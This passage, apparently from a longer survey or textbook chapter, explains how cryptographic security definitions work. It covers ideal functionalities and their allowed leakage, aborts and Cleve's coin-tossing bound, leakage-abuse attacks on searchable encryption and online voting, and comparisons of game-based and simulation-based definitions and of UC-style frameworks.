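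The simulator therefore needs some advantage over a real attacker, which may come from rewinding, an honest majority, a trapdoor, the keys of corrupted parties or an angel. The definition must specify the source, because even a commitment scheme is impossible if the simulator has no advantage, and the definition would accept insecure protocols if the advantage were too great.

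## Leakage and influence written into ideal functionalities

A simulator can use every power that the ideal functionality grants to the adversary, in addition to any trapdoor or angel. A functionality therefore specifies what an attacker may learn and do, as well as what the honest parties should get, and a security proof does not rule out anything the functionality permits. For example, if the leakage function of Canetti's secure-message functionality returned the whole message instead of its length, Alice could send her message unencrypted and the protocol would still provably realise the functionality, so the composition theorem would apply.

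An ideal functionality that allows the adversary no leakage or influence is usually impossible to realise, so its designer has to decide which attacks to accept, whether the trusted party is an auctioneer or an AI assistant.

### Delays and chosen inputs

An attacker who controls the network can hold back any message. UC functionalities therefore usually let the adversary decide when a party receives its output, and the adversary may wait forever. As a result, a protocol in which nobody ever sends anything realises the secure-message functionality, at least when no party is corrupted. When Alice submits a message, the simulator never allows delivery, so Bob outputs nothing in either world. Cryptographers exclude such protocols by separately requiring that the parties produce their outputs if the adversary corrupts nobody and delivers every message.

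The adversary also chooses the inputs of corrupted parties, since a trusted auctioneer cannot know what a cheater really wanted to bid. The functionality can still control what the adversary knows when choosing them. For example, an auctioneer who announced each bid as it arrived would let a cheater hear Alice's bid and then bid one dollar more.

A third common permission, to see the output first and then abort, gives up fairness, so it needs a better justification than convenience.

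### Why the adversary may abort

In Blum's coin-tossing protocol, a dishonest Alice knows the result as soon as Bob answers her commitment with his bit. If she wants a 1 and the result is 0, she can refuse to open the commitment. If Bob tosses a coin by himself whenever she refuses, he ends up with a 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

More rounds reduce this bias but cannot make it negligible, as Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty*. In a simplified version of the argument, the protocol has r rounds, and in each round Alice sends a message and Bob replies. Each party needs a rule for what to output if the other stops. Let a_i be the bit Alice would output after receiving only Bob's first i messages, and let b_i be the bit Bob would output after receiving only Alice's first i messages.

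Before any communication, a₀ and b₀ are independent fair coins, which agree with probability 1/2. (If one of them were not fair, the other party could bias the result by never taking part.) At the end, a_r and b_r always agree. The 2r messages therefore raise the probability of agreement by 1/2 in total, so at least one message raises it by 1/(4r) or more. Suppose this is Alice's i-th message, which changes Bob's bit from b_(i−1) to b_i. Alice already knows a = a_(i−1) and has two ways to cheat:

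- To favour 1, she sends the message if a = 1 and withholds it if a = 0. In both cases she then stops.
- To favour 0, she sends the message if a = 0 and withholds it if a = 1, and then stops.

The probability that Bob outputs 1 under the first strategy plus the probability that he outputs 0 under the second is

Pr[a = b_i] + Pr[a ≠ b_(i−1)] ≥ 1 + 1/(4r).

At least one strategy therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/(8r) or more. If the important message is one of Bob's, he can cheat in the same way. Because r is at most polynomial in the security parameter, the bias 1/(8r) is not negligible. To reduce it to 2^(−40), Alice and Bob would need at least 2^37 (about 137 billion) rounds.

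No two-party protocol can therefore replace a trusted party that always delivers a fair coin. If the functionality lets the adversary abort, Bob reports the abort instead of tossing his own coin, and Blum's protocol becomes acceptable. Alice can abort to avoid an unwanted result, but she cannot change it to the one she wants. The bias returns if Alice and Bob restart after every abort, because she can keep aborting until she likes the coin. A larger protocol that uses the functionality must account for this.

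*Characterization of Secure Multiparty Computation Without Broadcast* (2021) reserves the term *full security* for the stricter definition, in which the ideal-world adversary cannot abort early. The basic voting protocol of *Exact, Efficient and Information-Theoretically Secure Voting with an Arbitrary Number of Cheaters* (2010) lacks full security because a single dishonest voter can make the election abort. Except with exponentially small probability, colluding voters still learn only what the ideal functionality would reveal, even if the protocol aborts. They also cannot adapt their votes to those of others, and any result the protocol produces counts every honest ballot.

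That may be enough for a committee that can identify and exclude whoever keeps aborting, but it is poorly suited to a national election. Another option is to make aborting expensive by having each party lock up a cryptocurrency deposit. If a party stops after learning the output, the functionality uses its deposit to compensate the honest parties. As with covert adversaries, this works only if the deposit is worth more to the cheater than the abort.

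### What a search reveals

Cleve's theorem forces designers to permit aborts, but their reason for permitting leakage is more often efficiency. Suppose Alice keeps her encrypted emails on a server and wants to find the ones that contain a certain word. The server could send her everything, which would hide the word but defeat the purpose of storing the emails elsewhere. Searchable encryption is much faster. Alice uploads an encrypted index along with her emails, and for each search she sends a token that lets the server find the matching emails.

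The server then sees which emails match. Curtmola, Garay and colleagues (2006), in *Searchable Symmetric Encryption*, gave influential definitions that allow for this. In a common formulation, the specification includes two leakage functions. For a collection of documents D and a search for a word w, a typical choice is

L_setup(D) = the number of documents and their lengths

L_search(D, w) = which documents contain w, and which earlier searches were for the same word.

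The simulator receives only the values of these functions and must use them to produce an encrypted index, encrypted documents and search tokens that the server cannot distinguish from real ones. A scheme that meets the definition reveals nothing beyond these values to an efficient server, and such schemes exist under standard assumptions.

The definition doesn't specify what the server can infer from the permitted leakage. Zhang, Katz and Papamanthou (2016) showed in *All Your Queries Are Belong to Us* that the server can infer the search word if it can get its own documents into the collection. This is easy with email, because the server can write to Alice.

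Suppose there are 2^14 = 16,384 possible search words. The server gives each a 14-digit binary number and sends Alice 14 emails. The first contains every word whose number has 1 as its first digit, the second contains every word whose number has 1 as its second digit, and so on. Alice's software encrypts and uploads the emails, and the server recognises them by their length or time of arrival. When Alice later searches for a word, the server checks which of its 14 emails match, and this one search identifies the word with certainty. For example, if only the first, third and fourth emails match, the word's number is 10110000000000.

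These emails would be suspiciously long, at 8,192 words each. But if Alice's software rejects long emails, the server can spread the words over more, shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues found that natural countermeasures of this kind are easy to defeat. Once the server identifies the word, it also knows which of Alice's own emails contain it.

A server can also recover searches without planting anything. In *Query Recovery from Easy to Hard*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker statistics about similar documents and searches. Their Jigsaw attack first identifies the most distinctive searches, which return unusually many documents or occur unusually often, and then uses them to identify the rest. Once it has identified a search for "invoice", for example, the number of documents that search shares with an unidentified one is a clue to the other word.

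The attack identified about 90% of searches correctly on three datasets. Padding the results with false matches reduced this to about 60%, and randomly obscuring which documents match reduced it to about 85%. These figures depend on how closely the attacker's statistics resemble Alice's data, so they don't apply directly to a server that knows little about her. The injection attack doesn't depend on this resemblance.

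Neither attack contradicts the security proofs, because both would work just as well against a trusted party that kept Alice's emails and told the server the values of L_search. Cryptographers therefore call them leakage-abuse attacks. To judge whether a scheme is safe, a user has to study the leakage function separately, with some idea of what the server already knows.

### Tampering with a ballot box

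In an election, permission to influence the result can also leak information about votes. Many online voting systems publish encrypted ballots on a bulletin board, and a group of trustees decrypts only the result. *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy* (Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi, 2020) examines how private votes remain when the board is malicious. Earlier definitions assumed that every honest ballot reaches the board unchanged.

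An attack on the Helios voting system, which Cortier and colleagues attribute to Roenne, shows why this assumption matters. The attacker blocks Alice's first ballot but keeps a copy. Alice thinks something went wrong and votes again. The attacker then casts her first ballot in his own name. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only other voters and they choose different candidates. Without the attack, the result is a 1 to 1 tie, which doesn't reveal who chose whom. With it, Alice's candidate wins 2 to 1, so the attacker learns how she and Bob voted.

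How much a malicious board can do in Helios depends on whether honest voters take part and check that their ballots appear:

| Honest voters | What the board can do to the result |
|---|---|
| All vote and check | Add at most one vote for each dishonest voter |
| Some stay away, but all who vote check | Also cast votes for those who stayed away |
| Some stay away, and only some of the others check | Also remove the ballots of those who did not check |

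In the last case, suppose 100 honest people vote and only Alice and nine others check their ballots. The board can remove the other 90 ballots, which leaves Alice's vote hidden among ten votes instead of 100. If only Alice checks, the result reveals her vote, because the attacker knows all the votes it added.

Cortier and colleagues define a family of functionalities, so that a system such as Helios does not have to be classed as simply secure or insecure. Each functionality collects the votes and then lets the adversary submit a small program that edits the list before the count. The functionalities differ in which commands this program may contain, such as deleting the third ballot or inserting a new one. Fewer commands mean better privacy, so one can compare voting systems by the commands each has to allow. In Helios, a malicious server can replace the ballots of voters who do not check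 with ballots of its choice, while in Civitas it can drop them but not replace them. Of the three systems studied (Helios, Civitas and Belenios), only Civitas prevents the board from reordering ballots.

Cortier and colleagues prove that a system realises one of these functionalities by using a game in which the adversary tries to distinguish real ballots from fake ones. An auxiliary algorithm compares the honest ballots with the final board and works out how the adversary edited them. If the edits correspond to permitted commands and the count reveals nothing except the result, a system that is secure in the game realises the functionality. Their results assume that the setup and count are honest and that everyone sees the same board.

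Cortier and colleagues also show that each level of privacy in the family implies a corresponding form of verifiability, which is the ability of voters to make sure that their votes count. A board that could secretly remove everyone else's ballot would learn Alice's vote, so any system that protects her privacy must limit such removals.

*UC Modelling and Security Analysis of the Estonian IVXV Internet Voting System* (2021) models Estonia's online voting system using a functionality with an adjustable threshold, δ. This threshold lets the adversary alter a bounded number of ballots without raising an alert. Some such allowance is hard to avoid when few voters check their ballots. If each voter checks independently with probability 5%, ten altered ballots all escape notice with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. For 100 altered ballots, the probability is about 0.6%. A specification should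 state this allowance so that the authorities can compare it with the winning margin.

### Attacks on the functionalities themselves

All these permissions make functionalities long, and a long specification can permit an attack that its author never considered. Wikström, describing the trusted-party approach in his simplified framework, treats the security of an ideal functionality as something one sees by inspection. Arapinis, Cortier and colleagues dispute that inspection is enough in *Are ideal functionalities really ideal?* (2026). They present attacks on four functionalities, one each for electronic voting, secure multiparty computation, anonymous lotteries and smart metering, and conclude that none captures the properties one would intuitively expect.

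An attack that an ideal functionality permits is worse than a mistake in one proof, because no proof that a protocol realises the functionality can rule out the attack, even if the proof is correct. Some of these protocols may still be safe. A simulator need not use everything the functionality allows, so a protocol that leaks nothing may realise a functionality that permits leaks. But the proof doesn't show whether the protocol is vulnerable.

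Arapinis and colleagues propose treating a functionality as a protocol and proving game-based properties about it. A game-based definition specifies a task for the adversary and bounds the adversary's chance of success. For example, suppose an election functionality collects votes and gives the adversary the current count on request. The functionality's designer might have included this to match a real system that publishes a running total.

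In the game, the challenger tosses a secret coin. On heads, Alice votes for the first candidate and Bob for the second. On tails, they swap votes. The adversary must guess how the coin landed, and it always wins by asking for the count right after Alice votes.

A repaired functionality releases the count only once, after both have voted. Each candidate then has one vote from Alice and Bob whichever way the coin landed, so the adversary sees the same thing in both cases and wins with probability 1/2. If the functionality also lets the adversary delete a ballot, as the weaker functionalities for Helios do, the adversary deletes Bob's and wins every time. The game shows the effect of a permission that may look harmless in the program.

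The main theorem of Arapinis and colleagues is that any game-based security property of a functionality carries over to every protocol that realises it. The reason is simple if the challenger uses only what an environment can see, namely the parties' inputs and outputs and its conversation with the adversary. Suppose an adversary A wins the game against a protocol π with probability p. An environment can play the challenger and output 1 whenever A wins. Because π UC-realises the functionality F, there is a simulator S with which the same environment outputs 1 with probability at least p − μ in the ideal world, where μ is negligible. S is therefore an efficient adversary that wins against F with at least this probability. If no efficient adversary wins against F with probability above q, then

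p ≤ q + μ.

In the repaired election, q = 1/2, so no efficient adversary does noticeably better than guessing against any protocol that realises it. One proof about the functionality therefore covers every such protocol. The proof must hold for every efficient adversary that uses the functionality's permissions, including those that behave unlike any sensible attacker, because a simulator may be one of them.

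Arapinis and colleagues also repaired the four functionalities, defined a game for each set of properties, and proved that the repaired versions satisfy these games. They wrote the proofs in Squirrel, a proof assistant in which the user models protocols as processes and proves logical formulas about them step by step. Baelde, Koutsos and Lallemand explain in *A Higher-Order Indistinguishability Logic for Cryptographic Reasoning* that Squirrel's underlying approach gives these formulas a probabilistic, computational meaning. Squirrel proofs can therefore cover efficient attackers, as the games require. Squirrel checks the reasoning, but people still have to choose the games, and any property they don't express as a game remains unchecked.

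### Building a functionality from its properties

Arapinis and colleagues start with a functionality and test it with games. Garay, Kiayias and Zhou had earlier proposed starting with the games, in *Sound and Fine-grain Specification of Ideal Functionalities*. They observed that cryptographers kept revising their functionalities and often had several for the same task, some with errors. They blamed the usual top-down method, in which an author tries to capture every property at once and then weakens the functionality until some protocol can meet it.

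Their alternative gives all functionalities for a task the same template. The template notifies the adversary of every input and produces an output only when the adversary tells it to. Only two components vary:

- *suppress* decides which parts of an input to blank out before notifying the adversary. It always blanks out the same positions, whatever the input contains.
- *validate* checks each output the adversary proposes against the history of inputs and outputs, and halts the functionality if the output is unacceptable.

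The leakage is therefore specified in one place and the limits on influence in another. For digital signatures, the history contains every message that Alice has signed. One version of *validate* expresses unforgeability by halting if the adversary tries to get a signature accepted as Alice's on a message she never signed. When someone forges a signature, a real protocol accepts it rather than halting, so an environment can distinguish the protocol from the ideal world. Another version halts if the adversary tries to get a genuine signature rejected.

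One can then join the two versions into a functionality that halts in either case. A joined functionality hides everything that any of its components hides and blocks every output that any of them blocks. Joining also orders functionalities by strength, with A at least as strong as B if joining some functionality to B produces A. Garay and colleagues give step-by-step methods for translating two kinds of games into functionalities. Hiding games, such as the secrecy of a commitment, determine *suppress*, and consistency games, such as binding and unforgeability, determine *validate*. Any scheme that realises the resulting functionality also has the property defined by the original game.

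For commitments, the functionality derived from the games is equivalent to existing ones. It stops the bidder who copied Alice's commitment in the Pedersen auction, which the separate secrecy and binding games did not. The translation can therefore produce a stronger guarantee than the games it started from. For signatures and oblivious transfer, the derived functionalities differed from some earlier ones and exposed shortcomings in them. Garay and colleagues traced the oblivious transfer problem to UC's general notion of delayed output.

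The template cannot express fairness because it delivers outputs one after another. It also excludes coin tossing, because it is deterministic and intended for tasks whose outputs need not follow a particular probability distribution.

Even a good specification may be one that no protocol can meet. Canetti and Fischlin had shown that no protocol realises their commitment functionality without trusted setup, but this left open whether a more permissive functionality could be realised. In *Games and the Impossibility of Realizable Ideal Functionality*, Datta, Derek and colleagues found that for some tasks, including bit commitment, no functionality that satisfies a given game condition is realisable. Adding more permissions therefore cannot remove the need for setup if the functionality keeps the properties that make a commitment useful.

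## Simulation-based and game-based definitions compared

Many cryptographic definitions consist of a game, with no simulator or trusted party. For ordinary encryption, the standard game-based and simulation-based definitions accept exactly the same schemes. For more complicated tasks, the two kinds of definition can accept different schemes, and either can be stricter.

### A game for encryption

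In public-key encryption, Bob publishes a key pk and keeps the matching secret key. The standard game, chosen-plaintext indistinguishability, has an adversary A and a challenger that runs the honest programs:

1. The challenger generates Bob's keys and gives A the public key.
2. A chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a coin b, which is 0 or 1, encrypts m_b and gives A the ciphertext.
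4. A outputs 0 or 1 as its guess.

The advantage of A is

Pr[A outputs 1 if b = 1] − Pr[A outputs 1 if b = 0],

and the scheme is secure if no efficient A has more than a negligible advantage. The name refers to A's ability to encrypt any message it likes, since it has pk.

The adversary A has an advantage of 1 in this game against any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. It submits "hold" and "sell", encrypts "sell" with the public key and compares the result with the challenger's ciphertext. Public-key encryption must therefore be randomized. Rogaway cites this requirement as an idea that practitioners silently absorbed from Goldwasser and Micali's work.

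### The same property with a simulator

Goldwasser and Micali's own definition, semantic security, concerns what an eavesdropper can learn. In one modern form, an efficient algorithm M receives pk and chooses a message m, along with side information z that represents what the eavesdropper already knows. In the real world, the eavesdropper A receives pk, z and an encryption of m. In the ideal world, a simulator S receives pk, z and only the length of m. The scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient A there is an efficient S such that, for every efficient M,

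(pk, m, z, output of A) ≈ (pk, m, z, output of S).

To show that a scheme that passes the game is semantically secure, one can use the simulator from Lindell's proof, which runs A on an encryption of zeros. Suppose a distinguisher D tells the two worlds apart with advantage δ. An adversary for the game can then run M to obtain m, submit m and an equally long string of zeros, run A on the challenger's ciphertext, and use D's output on the result as its guess. D's input comes from the real world if the ciphertext contains m and from the ideal world if it contains zeros. The adversary therefore has advantage δ in the game, which must be negligible because the scheme passes the game.

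For the converse, suppose an adversary B has advantage δ in the game. One can assume that its two messages differ, since identical ones would not help B. Let M run B until it chooses m₀ and m₁, pick one of them at random as m, and put both messages and B's memory into z. The eavesdropper A resumes B from this memory and outputs B's guess. In the real world, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + δ/2. S sees only the length of m, which is the same for both messages, so its guess is right with probability at most 1/2. A distinguisher that compares the guess with m has advantage at least δ/2, so semantic security implies that δ is negligible.

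The game describes only one attack, but because the two definitions are equivalent, a scheme that resists it hides everything an eavesdropper might want to know. Cryptographers can therefore prove security with the simpler game-based definition and use the simulation-based one to explain what the proof guarantees.

However, semantic security doesn't cover an attacker who alters ciphertexts, so the game doesn't either. With ElGamal encryption, a bidder can encrypt a bid x as (g^x · h^t, g^t), where h is the public key and t is random. The scheme passes the game under the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption that no efficient algorithm given g^a and g^b can distinguish g^(ab) from a random group element. But a rival can multiply the first part by g to raise the bid by one, as in the Pedersen auction. A simulation-based definition rules out this attack only if it also compares what happens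 after the attacker sends something, as the UC definition does.

### A game that accepts a useless scheme

The equivalence fails when a key should reveal part of a message. In functional encryption, an authority issues restricted keys. Anyone with the key for k can compute F(k, x) from an encryption of x but should learn nothing else about x. *Functional Encryption*, by Boneh, Sahai and Waters, gives the example of a cloud service that can decrypt only the stored images that contain a particular face.

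In the natural game for this task, A can also request keys. If one of its keys gave different results on m₀ and m₁, A could tell which message was encrypted. The game must therefore require F(k, m₀) = F(k, m₁) for every key k that A obtains.

Let π be a permutation that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and suppose that everyone may learn π(x) even without a key. A sensible scheme publishes π(x) as the encryption of x, whereas a useless one publishes x itself. If x is a long random access code, the sensible scheme lets anyone check a code against π(x) without revealing x.

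Boneh and colleagues observe that the useless scheme passes the game. Because π is a permutation, π(m₀) = π(m₁) only if m₀ = m₁, so A must submit the same message twice and has nothing to distinguish. The scheme fails a simulation-based definition because the simulator receives only π(x) and would have to invert π to produce x.

To address the objection that the example abuses the information available without a key, Boneh and colleagues give a version in which a single key should reveal π(x). A scheme that puts x inside an ordinary public-key encryption still satisfies the game-based definition. They explain that the game does not test the secrecy of anything that F hides only by making it hard to compute. Since π(x) determines x, x counts as already known in the game.

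### A simulation-based definition that no scheme meets

Boneh and colleagues' simulation-based definition has the opposite problem. It rules out even identity-based encryption, a simple kind of functional encryption in which people encrypt messages to a name, such as an email address, and the key for that name decrypts them.

Suppose keys are at most ℓ bits long and n is the security parameter. The adversary receives encryptions of ℓ + n random bits, all addressed to the name 0. It hashes the public key and the ciphertexts, and requests the key for the name equal to the hash. It then requests the key for 0.

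The definition records the order of these requests, so the request for the hash forces the simulator to fix the ciphertexts before it learns the bits inside them. The simulator then needs a key that decrypts the ciphertexts to exactly those bits. As in Nielsen's proof about non-committing encryption, there are too few keys, and a suitable one exists with probability only about 2^(−n).

The simulator's failure does not mean that the adversary learns anything it shouldn't, and the simulator succeeds if it can program a random oracle. Boneh and colleagues show this for schemes in which anyone may see the rule that decides who can decrypt a message. They replace the trapdoor permutation in Nielsen's random-oracle scheme with any such scheme that meets the game-based definition. The result meets their simulation-based definition in the random oracle model.

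According to De Caro and Iovino, these results led to many papers on what is possible, but how to define security in a way that avoids both problems remained an open question. They proposed a definition that lets the simulator rewind.

### Definitions for passwords

In password-authenticated key exchange, two parties who share only a password agree on a strong key. An attacker can always take part in a session and try a guess, so a definition cannot require the attacker's chance of success to be negligible. It should require a new session for each guess, so that the attacker can't record one session and test a whole dictionary against it later.

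Bellare, David Pointcheval and Rogaway published the standard game in 2000. The challenger draws a password from a dictionary, and the adversary tries to distinguish a session's key from a random string. If there are N equally likely passwords and the adversary interferes with Q sessions, its advantage may exceed Q/N only by a negligible amount. For four-digit PINs and five sessions, Q/N is 5/10,000, or 0.05%.

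Canetti, Halevi and colleagues (2005), in *Universally Composable Password-Based Key Exchange*, objected that existing definitions assumed a known distribution of passwords and did not cover a protocol used inside a larger one. In their functionality, the environment supplies the passwords, and the adversary gets one guess against each party in a session. A correct guess lets the adversary choose that party's key, while a wrong guess gives the parties unrelated keys.

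Canetti and colleagues put the password guess into the functionality so that the composition theorem would apply and users could have related passwords. They could instead have kept the functionality for ordinary key exchange and tolerated a distinguishing advantage of 1/N. Their definition also covers a user who mistypes a password. They say earlier definitions guaranteed nothing in that case.

"Universally Composable Password-Based Key Exchange" (2005) proves that every protocol that realises its functionality also satisfies the game-based definition of Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway (2000). The converse fails, partly because the simulator has to submit the attacker's password guess before the session ends, so it must extract the guess from the attacker's messages without rewinding. In the SPAKE2 protocol, each party sends g^z · P^w, where w is the password, z is random and P is a public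 group element. This is a Pedersen commitment, which hides w perfectly, so the simulator cannot extract the guess from the message alone. SPAKE2 satisfies the game-based definition, but the proof that it is universally composable uses a weaker functionality, which lets the attacker submit its guess after the session.

*On the UC-(In)Security of PAKE Protocols Without the Random Oracle Model* (Kumar and Xu, 2025) examines the first efficient password protocol proved secure without a random oracle, which Katz, Ostrovsky and Yung published in 2001. The protocol satisfies the game-based definition under the DDH assumption. Kumar and Xu proved that it is not UC-secure in general, but that it is UC-secure in the algebraic group model under a stronger assumption. This model requires attackers to show how they computed each group element from the elements they received, which gives the simulator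 information that no real party has.

The stronger assumption is that no efficient algorithm, given g^a, can distinguish g^(a²) from a random element. An algorithm that breaks DDH also breaks this assumption. To test whether Z = g^(a²), one picks a random r and uses the algorithm to check whether Z^r is the Diffie–Hellman value for g^a and g^(ar).

UC security doesn't imply every game-based definition either. Xu (2025), in *Does the UC-Security Notion for PAKE Imply Game-Based Security?*, found a counterexample for a variant of the game that Katz, Ostrovsky and Yung published in 2009. The usual functionality reveals to the adversary whether its guess was right. Xu proved that UC security with a functionality that does not reveal this does imply security under the variant. Calling UC security the stronger notion is therefore misleading unless one specifies the functionality and the game.

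As with secure messaging, a protocol that doesn't work can realise the password functionality, and here it can do so even if both parties produce outputs. Roy and Xu's *A Universally Composable PAKE with Zero Communication Cost* considers a protocol in which two parties send no messages and output independent random keys. This protocol realises the standard functionality because the simulator can submit an impossible password as its guess against each party, and the functionality then gives them unrelated keys, as in the real world.

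Game-based definitions usually avoid this by separately requiring that honest parties agree on a key when nobody interferes. Roy and Xu proved that changing the functionality alone cannot add this requirement, because the functionality has no information about whether an attacker is tampering with the messages. To solve this, they add the network to the model as a third party and let only corrupted parties disrupt a session.

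### When the two styles agree

In a threshold signature scheme, a group can sign a message only if enough of its members cooperate. In *UC4Free! Existing Threshold Signatures are UC Secure*, Bobolz, Crites and colleagues (2026) defined games for the main properties of such schemes, including different levels of unforgeability, adaptive corruption and robustness. They then expressed the same properties in an ideal functionality and proved that a scheme UC-realises this functionality if and only if it satisfies the game-based definitions. As a result, a wide range of existing schemes are universally composable without modification. Bobolz and colleagues first had to fix gaps in earlier definitions, so a proof based on an older game may not be enough to show UC security.

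Ordinary signatures show why a simulation-based definition can be equivalent to a game-based one. The simulator can generate the keys and run the real signing program because it is allowed to know the messages. It does not have to extract a hidden guess or explain an old ciphertext. The environment notices a difference only if the real scheme accepts a signature that the functionality rejects as a forgery, and producing such a forgery is how an adversary wins the game.

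Game-based definitions can also help repair a functionality. Adaptor signatures, which many blockchain protocols use, remain incomplete until someone supplies a particular secret. In *Universally Composable Adaptor Signatures*, Gerhart, Rausch and Schröder (2025) showed that an earlier functionality for these signatures failed to guarantee two core properties and that no scheme could realise it. They based their replacement on the latest game-based definitions.

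### Choosing a style

Jaeger argues that a security definition should model real uses meaningfully, be strong enough to prove larger protocols secure, and be weak enough that schemes that ought to be secure meet it. The game-based definition of functional encryption is too weak for some functions, and the simulation-based definition is too strong.

Rogaway prefers simple, pessimistic definitions for basic building blocks, even if more complex ones would be more faithful. In the standard game for a block cipher such as AES, the adversary can request the encryption of any block it chooses, which few real attackers can do. Rogaway argues that the definition works, since AES seems to meet it and designers can use it to prove larger constructions secure. He also thinks that fewer alternating quantifiers make a theory more accessible. A game-based definition quantifies only over adversaries, while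 UC security quantifies over adversaries, simulators and environments.

Jaeger warns that definitions that are hard to work with lead authors to make errors or only sketch their proofs. For example, a paper announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024) found flaws in six of the seven existing results on the UC security of the password protocols EKE and OEKE.

The main argument for simulation-based definitions is that they support composition. Skrobot and Lancrenon (2018), in *On Composability of Game-Based Password Authenticated Key Exchange*, point out that the key from a password protocol is normally used in another protocol to encrypt data, and that game-based models alone do not guarantee that the combination is secure. The same gap affected Smart-ID, a signature service with over three million users in five countries. Its signing protocol had only a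 game-based proof until *Universally Composable Server Supported Signatures for Smartphones* provided UC functionalities for it.

A definition can contain a simulator and still fail to compose. Jaeger examined simulation-based definitions from 2020 for encryption with adaptive corruption. They seemed unable to support even a proof that security for one user implies security for many, which is routine for most game-based definitions. Such a proof replaces one user at a time and, like the proof of the composition theorem, runs several copies of the simulator. The 2020 definitions let the simulator depend on the adversary and gave it full control of the random oracle, so several copies could not work side by side. Jaeger's version requires one simulator for all adversaries and has everyone share a single oracle, which both the simulator and the adversary can program.

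## Competing frameworks and their disagreements

Several frameworks besides Canetti's define security with a simulator and prove a composition theorem. They differ in how they describe the machines that run the protocol. These details determine which protocols a framework can express and occasionally which ones it accepts as secure. The main alternatives to Canetti's UC are:

- Reactive simulatability, which Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner proposed independently of Canetti and later developed with Michael Backes.
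- The IITM model of Ralf Küsters, named after its "inexhaustible" interactive Turing machines. *iUC* builds on this model and adds ready-made conventions for parties, sessions and corruption.
- GNUC ("GNUC's not UC"), which Hofheinz and Shoup (2011), in *GNUC*, built from scratch because they expected that repairing UC would make it even more complex.
- Two simplified versions of UC, one by Wikström and one, called SUC, by Canetti, Asaf Cohen and Lindell.
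- Constructive cryptography, which Ueli Maurer developed, partly with Renato Renner. Here a protocol builds a better resource, such as a private channel, out of weaker ones.

### What counts as efficient

An algorithm that works alone is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the security parameter n. Efficiency is harder to define for a network of machines, since they can send each other messages and create new machines. Suppose each machine may run for a time proportional to the length of the messages it receives. Two machines that answer every message with one twice as long obey this rule, but a one-bit message grows to 2^n bits after n replies.

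One remedy, originally used in reactive simulatability, is to limit each machine's total steps to a fixed polynomial in the security parameter n, whatever messages it receives. But an attacker can then use up a server's steps with junk messages, so that it stops responding to honest users.

UC treats running time as a currency. Rausch, Küsters and Chevalier, in *Embedding the UC Model into the IITM Model*, describe the current rule. Messages can carry tokens, called import, and a machine may take at most

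p(tokens received − tokens passed on)

steps, where p is a fixed polynomial. It must also hold at least n tokens to run at all. If the environment starts with n³ tokens, at most n² machines can hold enough of them at once. No machine can copy tokens, so the system as a whole runs in polynomial time, and the two machines that keep doubling their messages soon have to stop.

The 2005 version of UC used the length of the inputs instead of tokens, so parties had to pad their inputs with meaningless characters to give their subroutines enough time. Hofheinz and Shoup objected that a specification then depends on its implementation. For example, an auction that uses an ideal secure channel would need inputs long enough to cover the running time of whatever encryption later replaces the channel. Their own definition avoids padding except perhaps in extreme cases. It also guarantees that a protocol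 stays efficient when one efficient subroutine replaces another. They point out that some rival definitions lack this property, including one that Hofheinz proposed with two colleagues in 2009.

The IITM model has no tokens and limits the system as a whole. The environment must stay within one polynomial bound whatever it is connected to. A protocol is acceptable if it runs in polynomial time together with any such environment, except in a negligible fraction of runs. The bound on the combined system may depend on the environment, so a server can answer as many messages as the environment can send. According to Rausch and colleagues, *The IITM model* had already shown that this rule permits natural protocols that UC cannot express.

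The rule also permits more simulators. Rausch and colleagues prove that if time-lock puzzles (puzzles that take at least a set amount of computation to solve) exist, some protocols are secure in the IITM model but not in UC, because every simulator that works exceeds UC's time limits.

The simplified frameworks avoid most of the difficulty of limiting running time. Wikström's framework and SUC both fix the set of parties in advance, so no machine can create others during the run and simple time limits are enough.

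### How machines get their names

In UC, a machine's full identity consists of its program, a party identifier and a session identifier. When a protocol machine sends an input to an identity that doesn't exist yet, the system creates a machine with that identity.

In the 2005 version, the adversary could create machines this way too. Hofheinz and Shoup consider an auction in which each bidder sends messages through a secure-channel subroutine. The adversary could create Alice's channel machine before she did and bid in her name while she still counted as honest. Corrupting only the channel machine had the same effect. This was a problem for the simulator because the ideal auction has just one machine for Alice, and the rules did not make clear whether the simulator could corrupt it. In the current version, the adversary can contact only machines that already exist.

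GNUC gives machines names that resemble file paths. If Alice's auction program calls a channel program, the channel's session name is the auction's name followed by one more component. The name records the chain of calls that created the machine and determines the program the machine runs. To corrupt a machine, the adversary must first corrupt every machine above it in the chain, so an adversary that controls Alice's channel also controls Alice.

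The IITM model has no built-in identifiers. The system offers an incoming message to the existing copies of a machine in order of creation, and each copy runs a short test to accept or reject it. If they all reject it, the system offers it to a new copy. Designers write the test, so the parties to a session need not share an identifier from the start, as they must in UC. This suits protocols such as a browser's first contact with a website, where the two sides have not yet agreed on anything. *iUC* gives designers a standard naming scheme, which Graf, Küsters and Rausch describe in *AUC* as a triple of party, session and role, such as (Alice, auction 17, bidder).

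Wikström's framework needs no session identifiers because every machine exists from the start and has fixed connections. Reactive simulatability also connects machines through fixed, named ports. As a result, neither framework can directly describe a system whose number of sessions depends on what happens during the run.

### Who delivers the messages

In these frameworks, generally only one machine runs at a time, and it activates another by sending it a message. Even an ideal auctioneer therefore cannot send the result to two bidders simultaneously, and the model must specify who decides what happens next.

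| Framework | How messages travel between parties |
|---|---|
| Reactive simulatability | Through buffers. A designated machine decides when each buffer releases a message. |
| UC and the IITM model | Through the adversary, unless the parties use an ideal functionality |
| GNUC | Through the adversary or an ideal functionality, never directly between parties in a session |
| SUC | Through a router. The adversary decides when to deliver a message but cannot alter it. |
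| Wikström | Through a separate machine that represents the network |
| Constructive cryptography | Through a channel that is itself a resource |

Wikström argues that UC becomes complex partly because it has to specify what the adversary may do to each kind of message. In his framework, the designer puts these rules in the network machine. An authenticated channel is then a trivial functionality, and the composition theorem is almost obvious from a drawing of the connected machines. SUC builds authenticated channels into the model, which is convenient for standard joint computations but makes it unsuitable for studying how parties authenticate messages.

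### Whether to fix a machine model at all

*Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (2024) criticises most UC frameworks for being built from the bottom up. Their designers choose a kind of Turing machine, message formats, schedulers and an addressing system before they can state any theorem about security.

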